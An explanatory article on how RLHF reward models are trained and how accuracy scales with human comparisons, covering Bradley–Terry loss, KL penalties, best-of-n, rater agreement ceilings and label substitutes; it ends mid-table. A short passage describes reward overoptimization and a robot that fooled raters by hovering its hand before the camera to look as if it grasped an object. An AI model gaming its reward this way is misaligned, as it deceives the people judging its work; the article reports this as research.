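# How far a learned reward model can stretch a small set of human judgments

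## How comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot easily specify in a program. People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks, then use its scores to train the first system on far more outputs than anyone could read. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the method as an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems and explains that it needs human choices because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

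*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the pipeline for language models its familiar form. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate them. The result was the starting policy, where "policy" means the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Contractors then ranked several sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team optimized the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

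### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that people made fewer errors and took less time comparing items than scoring them in all seven of their experiments. Comparisons did better even though each carries only a single bit, while a score out of a hundred can take a hundred values and scores can be sorted into comparisons. Each experiment had 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some scored items and others compared the same items in pairs, and the researchers converted the scores into orderings so that they could count errors in the same way. On distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted scores 46%, and the median participant took 84 seconds to compare and 305 to score. The margin was only 29% against 31%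 on rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging text, where the researchers measured disagreement between participants because no right answer existed.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for comparisons on a matter of taste. Fifteen art experts both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when comparing and 0.697 when rating. Comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. People use rating scales differently, and comparisons do not require a shared scale.

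Comparisons also have drawbacks. They rank answers but don't place them on an absolute scale, which is why Zhao and colleagues kept some ratings as anchors. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats ratings as the cheaper kind of judgment and finds that they give rough information quickly but fail to separate the best items, a task for which comparisons are worth the extra expense. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, reports that placing two answers side by side can magnify differences that hardly matter, such as tone. It also notes that comparisons can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce a circle, so a reward model has to treat it as noise.

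### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

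To obtain the scores, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the observed choices probable. The quantity to minimise, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for summaries of Reddit posts, is the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

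Suppose the untrained reward model gives response A a score of 0.2 and response B a score of 0.7, but the rater prefers A. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38, and the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has a magnitude of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a step size of 1, A moves to 0.82 and B to 0.08. The model now gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.68, and the loss falls to 0.39. A second step would change the scores only about half as much (1 − 0.68 = 0.32), because the updates shrink as the model gives the rater's choice a higher probability.

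Training a reward model on a comparison changes weights that the network uses for every prompt and response, so one comparison shifts the scores of answers no one has rated as well as the two being compared. Any ability to generalize from a small set of judgments comes from these shared weights, as do the mistakes in scoring unrated answers.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, so 36 comparisons from one ranking are less useful for training than 36 from different prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

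### From scores to a new policy

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to put the scores to work. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this would chase the score wherever it led, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the policy as it stood before optimization. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

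average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from π, π₀ the reference policy and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when the new policy's responses are typically twice as probable under it as they were under the old one. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

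The objective has an exact solution in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final policies, which makes the same lead multiply the odds by e^20, about 485 million. Reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum, but those policies did end up 14 and 18 nats from where they began.

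A simpler method involves no training of the policy at all. In best-of-n, a developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A short calculation gives the distance this covers. Rank all possible responses by score and let u be the fraction that score below the chosen one. For a single random draw u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection has raised the probability of a response at that rank. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), so

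KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Four samples give 0.64 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0, so going from a thousand samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried at most 60,000 samples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Researchers long treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Drawing more samples can at most raise the selected output's probability from one half to one, a distance of 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually true for paragraphs of free text but can be far from true for one-word answers.

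KL divergence, measured in nats, is a fair measure of how far one method has pushed a policy from its starting point, but it is poorly suited to comparing methods. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, raters judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally good at the same average reward, though the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point.

### Where the hope of cheap supervision came from

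The belief that a small amount of human judgment can be enough to train an agent rests largely on Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The agent never saw the task's true reward, but after 700 of these comparisons it performed nearly as well on the robot tasks as an agent trained with that reward. The agent also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

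People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, or about 0.1% according to the abstract of the conference proceedings version by Christiano and colleagues. Labels had become so cheap that the researchers saw little point in reducing the number further. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

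The evidence behind these figures was limited. Each human-feedback curve for the robots came from a single run, and the researchers labelled the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves. Atari games needed 5,500 human labels and gave mixed results, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The small labelling effort did not carry over to language either. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons for a single summarization task, which took thousands of hours of labelling. Two features of the 2017 design also matter for later work: people kept labelling while the agent improved, and the system chose which clips to show them.

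### A reward model in the place of people

Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests without people, using a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. These tests somewhat overstated how well the method works with human labels. On the robot tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as labels from the program, and on Atari they often did about as well as a set of the program's labels that was 40% smaller.

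Text has no true reward to measure against, so Gao and colleagues used the score from the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a stand-in, called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. They then optimized a policy against the proxy and recorded both scores as the KL divergence grew. With enough optimization, the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, a pattern known as overoptimization.

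Most later studies use some version of this arrangement because it costs less than collecting human judgments. Researchers would need a very large number of judgments to measure a policy's quality at dozens of stages of training, for many sizes of reward model and dataset, especially since the differences are often small. With a gold model, they pay only to run the model.

Using a gold model is convenient but less realistic, partly because its labels lack the inconsistency of human judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time, or 58.6% for pairs they had first called only slightly different. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Getting the same result would therefore likely take more human labels than synthetic ones. The similarity between the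 models could bias the results in the same direction. The gold and proxy models were both derived from GPT-3, and it is probably easier to train a small network to imitate a larger related one than to imitate a person. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep the findings from transferring to real raters.

The most serious omission, according to Gao and colleagues, is the gap between what raters choose and what they want. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The raters approved, and their labels were consistent. A reward model could have predicted those labels perfectly, and the robot would still have failed. InstructGPT had a milder version of the problem, since its raters had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts intended.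 Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect this kind of failure, because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good by definition. The synthetic results measure how well a proxy stands in for its labels, and the gap between those labels and what people want is an additional source of error.

### Trained on one distribution, used on another

Even with perfect raters, optimization can move the policy away from the labelled distribution, the prompts and responses that people judge, which is where the reward model's evidence comes from. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from policies that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. A rater who sees nine random responses to a prompt has less than a 1% chance of seeing one from the top thousandth by the reward model's score, but best-of-1,000 sampling typically returns a response from about that region.

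The reward model's own scores also selected the new outputs, so they are not a neutral sample of unfamiliar text. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy produces more of that kind, and the reward model's errors are therefore most frequent among the outputs the policy is learning to favor. Stiennon and colleagues recognized this problem early. Their reward model had learned from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries, and they could not tell in advance how far they could optimize against it before its scores became useless.

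"Label efficiency", the improvement obtained per human comparison, is ambiguous because improvement can be measured in two ways. One is how often the reward model picks the response people preferred among ordinary outputs of the reference policy. The other is how good the policy's responses are once they no longer resemble those outputs. A thousand extra comparisons might improve the first measure a lot and the second only a little. This leaves open how far a fixed set of judgments can improve a policy whose outputs those judgments never covered.

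## How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which a reward model picks the response people preferred. It is the easier measure of improvement to obtain, because researchers only have to set some comparisons aside before training. When those comparisons come from the same prompts and policies as the training data, accuracy depends mainly on the number of labels, the size of the network and how consistently people judge.

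### What a doubling of labels buys

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Held-out accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data and about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size.

Each doubling of the number of comparisons adds about 1.1 points, so accuracy grows with the logarithm of that number and later labels add much less than early ones. Going from 8,000 to 9,000 comparisons adds 1.1 × log₂(9/8) = 0.19 points, while going from 64,000 to 65,000 adds 0.02. Five more points would take 5 / 1.1 = 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times as many labels, so a team with 64,000 comparisons would need about 1.5 million. A network seven times as large would add the same five points, if both trends continued that far.

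Anthropic found a similar pattern in conversations with a chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used about 96,000 comparisons of which answer was more helpful and 44,000 of which was more harmful. Across seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of both data and model size. The trends were more regular when the models were trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, and less regular on some other data, including the Reddit summaries. The figure of 1.1 points per doubling, which comes from one dataset, may therefore not hold for others.

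Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, gathering over 1.4 million in weekly batches. Accuracy was still rising when collection ended, and larger reward models did better on similar amounts of data. Even so, the final helpfulness model was right on only 63.2% of Meta's own test comparisons, many of which were close calls. It was right 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when the rater had called it negligibly better or was unsure. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons across large datasets for chat, images and code were also close calls, with small preference margins. Accuracy figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, because an equally good reward model will score lower on a dataset with more close calls.

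*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason for the logarithmic shape. It trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Voters tended to favour the longer answer. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" takes few labels to learn, and most of the later labels go towards learning the exceptions. Until it has learned them, the reward model relies on length more heavily than the voters do.

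### The first two thousand comparisons

The logarithmic trend may not extend down to very small datasets. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of every size they had on different numbers of comparisons, all labeled by their gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, none did much better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Beyond that point, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

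A reward model trained on a small dataset might do poorly only because one pass through the data updates the weights too few times. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes over the same comparisons, which did not change the gold score after optimization. A single pass over four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, gave a substantially better result, so the improvement came from the new judgments.

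Extra passes over the same human labels can even make a reward model less accurate. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between responses to about 5,300 prompts. The models were more accurate on held-out MultiPref comparisons after two passes than after three. The third pass improved results on a different benchmark, mostly in recognising answers that strayed from the prompt.

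The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is less certain than the result about repetition. Gao and colleagues were surprised that large models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to start improving. They noted that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artifact of their setup. The threshold might also be higher with human labels, which are noisier than the gold model's. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits one smooth curve to the gains in a policy's reward over a range that starts at 600 comparisons. Other models and tasks may have a different threshold or none, so the 2,000 figure is best treated as a warning about small datasets.

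### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even with many comparisons, a reward model cannot reliably predict a choice that a second rater would have reversed. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and that the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Given those margins, the labellers were not necessarily more reliable than the researchers who had trained them. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time.

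It is tempting to take such a figure as the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but the limit is usually higher. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 72% between raters implies that each rater labels correctly with probability p = 0.83. A perfect reward model would then match 83% of individual labels, 11 points above the agreement between raters. The match rate is higher because a perfect model disagrees with a rater only when the rater is wrong, while a disagreement between two raters can come from either one's mistake.

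The limit is lower if disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of pair. Suppose the raters all agree on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. Two raters still agree 72% of the time (44% plus half of 56%), but no model can match more than 72% of the labels. The actual limit is between 72% and 83%.

Majority votes help locate the ceiling because they cancel out independent mistakes but can't help when everyone is choosing at random. If each rater is right 83% of the time (p = 0.83), a majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree with an equally reliable researcher about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took majority votes on comparisons that several labellers had judged, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is close to the prediction for independent mistakes, so the ceiling for their data was probably nearer to 83%. The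 researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the original disagreement must have come from oversights or unsettled criteria, although people who discuss a choice also persuade one another.

Label noise also makes progress look slower than it is. If a reward model picks the better response with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of the raters', its measured accuracy is

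a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p).

With p = 0.83, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 76%, so a real improvement of ten points appears as fewer than seven. By the same arithmetic, a measured gain of 1.1 points per doubling would correspond to a real gain of about 1.7. The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are random. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a reward model that learns the bias scores higher as a result.

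Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, so a reward model can be more reliable than the individual raters whose choices it was trained on. Bai and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and on a sample of about 320 comparisons they agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

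More recent studies also report ceilings, and some of those ceilings are wrong. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. Its trained model reaches 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous examples. But if the experts' mistakes were independent, a model could match one expert's label up to about 83% of the time, which leaves much more room for improvement.

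*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calculates two accuracy ceilings for a task with even less agreement. Groups of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphics, and the researchers scored models by how often they matched the majority. The designers split three to two on 46.6% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and were unanimous on 17.3%. A model that always matched the clear majorities and guessed on the three-to-two splits would score 76.7%. The average designer sided with the majority 74.1% of the time, which the researchers used as the standard for a single rater. Their small trained model scored 61.1%, apparently well short of that standard.

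That standard is too generous to the designers, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would each be in the majority 69% of the time. Comparing each designer with the other four, with half credit for ties, lowers the standard to about 60%. By that measure, the trained model was already about as good as a designer.

Teams can reduce noise by paying several people to judge each pair. On a fixed budget, collecting three labels per pair cuts the number of pairs to a third, which lowers accuracy by about 1.7 points at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured. They usually collected one label per pair. Discarding doubtful labels mostly hurt their reward model, since low-confidence labels were still better than none.

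Kaufmann and colleagues made better use of repeated judgments. Four crowdworkers had judged each MultiPref pair, and Kaufmann's team trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the two scores when the crowdworkers agreed more strongly. With about 30% fewer pairs, the model matched the benchmark accuracy of ordinary training, and with the full dataset it scored 3 points higher. But each pair required four judgments. Collecting one judgment each on four times as many pairs would double the number of pairs twice, which is worth 2.2 points on the Reddit summaries, so the advantage per human judgment may be small. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

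### Which judgments improve with scale

The largest of these experiments suggests that more data helps with some kinds of judgment but not others. Wang and colleagues tested their Stack Exchange reward models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of comparisons from other sources, and measured loss as well as accuracy. These tests go beyond the labelled distribution, but they separate abilities that a single accuracy figure combines.

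Reward models of every size became steadily better at spotting planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. The loss on these tests fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by a constant proportion. Model size mattered more on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and science. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and became worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

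There was no such trend on matters of taste. Wang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, along with expert ratings and choices made by GPT-4. In each case the loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes it rose. They suspected that style was the cause, because with more training their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the raters still favoured long answers. When they corrected for style, the largest model did outperform the 7-billion-parameter one on the human judgments, but more data still didn't help. The results for the expert ratings were also flat, and the correction barely changed them, so style can't be the whole explanation. Disagreement between raters probably explains part of it. The tastes of Stack Exchange voters may also differ from those of the test raters in ways that no amount of Stack Exchange data would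 fix.

The votes were still useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further on about 7,000 comparisons by paid annotators. Its accuracy on a test of misleading answers was then 86.6%, against 78.9% for a model that had skipped the forum votes and 83.4% for one trained on about 800,000 ordinary comparisons and no votes. On the Chatbot Arena preferences, the model trained on 800,000 comparisons was the most accurate, at 66.2%, while the 7,000 comparisons gave 64.9% with the votes and 63.3% without them. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier pattern, in which the models learned more about errors than about taste from the forum votes.

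### More prompts or more responses

A team can enlarge a dataset by adding prompts or by collecting more judgments on the prompts it already has. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the two options for mathematics. They started with 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. They then fixed the number of solutions at 40 and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. For the same total amount of data, reward models trained on more questions were better at picking out correct solutions. The advantage was larger when the models chose among 64 solutions than among 4. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not fully apply to preferences. It does agree with the InstructGPT team's experience that many pairs from one prompt are less useful than the same number from different prompts.

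The paper is better known for a more pessimistic finding. When Hou and colleagues optimized a policy against a fixed reward model on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and programming tests levelled off early. The prompts had no human labels, so the experiment shows little about the value of more comparisons. The reward model did improve when they gave it more data.

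Later work supports the finding about prompts but also limits where it applies. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding newly collected training prompts made the policy noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) argues that the plateau does not apply to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where a program can often check the answer. It cites an experiment in which training on 7,500 mathematics problems reached a plateau while training on 57,000 kept producing gains. This difference is consistent with Hou and colleagues' own suspicion that errors in the reward model were holding the policy back.

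The accuracy curve also depends on how the responses in each pair are chosen. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs that set the best of several responses against either a random one or the worst. Training on 2,048 pairs built from 16 responses each gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs built from two, but an existing reward model had sorted the responses. A person who compared responses two at a time would need at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16, or about 31,000 for the smaller dataset, against 8,192 for the larger one. The smaller dataset therefore saves human work only when a machine does most of the judging, as it did for much of the dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose reward models learned from 26 million pairs.

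## What can replace human comparisons

Gaining five more points of held-out accuracy can take 23 times as many comparisons, which makes other sources of the same information attractive. Researchers have tried unlabelled text, the judgments of language models and comparisons made by other people. Where these substitutes work, they work because the reward model starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from text, which is also why a few thousand human comparisons work.

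### What is left for the labels to teach

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so 5,000 of them carry at most 5,000 bits. That is far too little to teach a network with billions of weights to read an essay or check a sum, but it may be enough to choose among things the network can already detect. For each prompt x and response y, a pretrained language model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, h(x, y), called activations. The layer that developers add to make a reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

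r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

If one combination of activations already tracks accuracy and another tracks length, developers need the comparisons only to find weights w that favour accuracy. They usually adjust the rest of the network too, but they start from those features.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, looked for such features in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They froze each model and trained only the weights w, called a linear probe, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Accuracy peaked above 75% on Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4, and at about 60% on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Models with only pretraining did about as well as models that had also had preference training. Memorised labels can't explain the accuracy on Nectar, since a probe on Llama 2, which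 Meta released four months before Nectar appeared, reached 78%.

The study treats 60% as close to the ceiling on Anthropic's data because raters agree on only about 63% of those comparisons. As with the Reddit summaries, the ceiling is probably higher, about 75% if raters' mistakes are independent, which leaves a sizeable gap for further training to close.

### Learning from text nobody labelled

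In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made comparisons out of ordinary web pages. They split each passage into a beginning and an ending. The beginning serves as the prompt, its true ending as the preferred response, and the endings of other passages in the same batch as rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons that no person has to read. They trained the reward model on these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps its scores from growing too large.

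The team trained reward models on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical web text and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, and on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. Scores rose on both. On RewardBench 2, a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained up to 7.7 points on average and 16.1 on mathematics. It also gained 5.4 on safety, even though the training text was not about safety. But it started from a low score and finished at 36.2, while the *Skywork-Reward-V2* model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 74.7.

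The choice of wrong endings also matters. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at the ends of sentences, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this happened because their way of finding sentence boundaries discarded many neighbouring passages, so most of the wrong endings came from unrelated pages and were easy to reject.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical reason. A reward model trained on such pairs, if nothing limits what it can learn, ends up with a score proportional to

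log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)],

plus a constant, where p is the probability that y is the true response to x and q is the probability that it turns up as a wrong one. If the wrong responses come from unrelated pages, almost anything on the right topic has a high ratio, whether or not it is accurate. To teach accuracy, the wrong response has to be on the same topic and differ in a fact.

Li and colleagues built their comparisons from image captions. They changed one detail of a genuine caption, for example turning a red fence into a blue one, and trained a linear probe on a frozen vision-language model to prefer the original. They used human labels only to choose which layer of the network to read. Their largest version matched or beat GPT-4o as a judge on three benchmarks.

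The choice of edits still determined what the probe learned, sometimes in ways that a benchmark score did not show. Li and colleagues trained two probes on 15,000 pairs each, one on edits that were easy for another network, CLIP, to detect and one on edits that were hard. Their accuracy on the main benchmark was almost identical, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On judging hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the picture), the probe trained on easy edits scored 72.0% and the one trained on hard edits scored 78.4%. On reasoning, the probe trained on easy edits was 6.6 points better.

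Fan and colleagues used their best reward model, trained on web text alone, to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two Skywork reward models raised the same policy to 41.9% and 43.9%. A control reward model, with the same starting network, a random final layer and no training on web text, raised it to 39.9%. The web text therefore accounts for only about two of the 15 points, so the experiment is weaker evidence that web text alone can improve a policy than the full gain suggests.

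Unlabelled data may be more useful as preparation for human labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first trained a language model to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without indicating which was better. They then trained it on labelled pairs to say which response was better, "A" or "B". In their cleanest test, a reward model trained only on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries was right 56.5% of the time. First training the model on 100,000 unlabelled pairs raised accuracy to 71.6%, or 74.7% when all those pairs were summaries too.

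In the same work, a model trained on 3,000 labelled summaries reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. But the first model had already learned from 400,000 labelled comparisons of other kinds, so only the number of labels for the new task was small.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of preparation, called POLAR. The reward model first trains on responses sampled from many language models. Given a prompt and a reference response, it learns to score a second response from the model that wrote the reference above a response from a different model. People then rank three responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference.

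Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks. The average rose from 56.5 to 63.2 with the full method, to 60.8 without the unlabelled stage, and to 59.7 with an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings. The unlabelled stage contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points. POLAR needs a good reference response for every prompt used in reinforcement learning. A person or a strong language model has to write it, which offsets some of the effort saved on labelling.

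### Letting the model label its own data

A pretrained model may already have a fairly good idea of which answers are helpful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study led from Anthropic, looked for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. They gave each possible set the score

U = α · (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

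where P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label after reading the other labelled examples, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the labels say that honesty is more harmless than lying. The model will then find it more probable that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, because both labels fit the same idea of harmlessness. The second term rules out labels such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for the same pair. Without it, the search on helpfulness data almost always ended with the same label on every example.

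Trying every combination of labels is impossible with thousands of examples, so the search goes step by step. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable, repairs any contradictions and computes the new score. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then train a reward model on the finished labels.

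On Alpaca, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, this method reached 68.0% accuracy without human labels, while training on human labels reached 65.5%. Each human training label came from one crowdworker, but the test used the majority of four, so part of the advantage is probably due to noise in the human training labels.

With Anthropic's own models, whether the unsupervised method beat human labels depended on the number of labels and the strength of the model. Averaged over the parts of RewardBench, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, though the unsupervised model had about ten times as many examples. When both had 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised method kept a slight lead with Haiku but lost with Sonnet, the stronger model. Human labels raised Sonnet to 66% on two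 difficult test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where most of the other reward models were close to chance.

The paper also includes a case in which the method had to fail, where the preferred poem in each generated pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's own labels were no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to this preference. Choosing the standard is the one job of human comparisons that a model's internal consistency can't do. A handful of labels or none may be enough if people want something close to the model's existing concept of "helpful", but they have to specify any other standard themselves.

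### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe on 500 human-labelled comparisons, using the model's activations from just past the middle of the network. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 new pairs. They used those labels to train a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

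To see how many human labels the probe labels could replace, they compared the policy trained on probe labels with policies trained by DPO on growing numbers of Anthropic's human comparisons. For each pair of policies, a language model judged their responses to 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the policy trained on probe labels, minus the percentage on which it preferred the policy trained on human comparisons.

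| Policy | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
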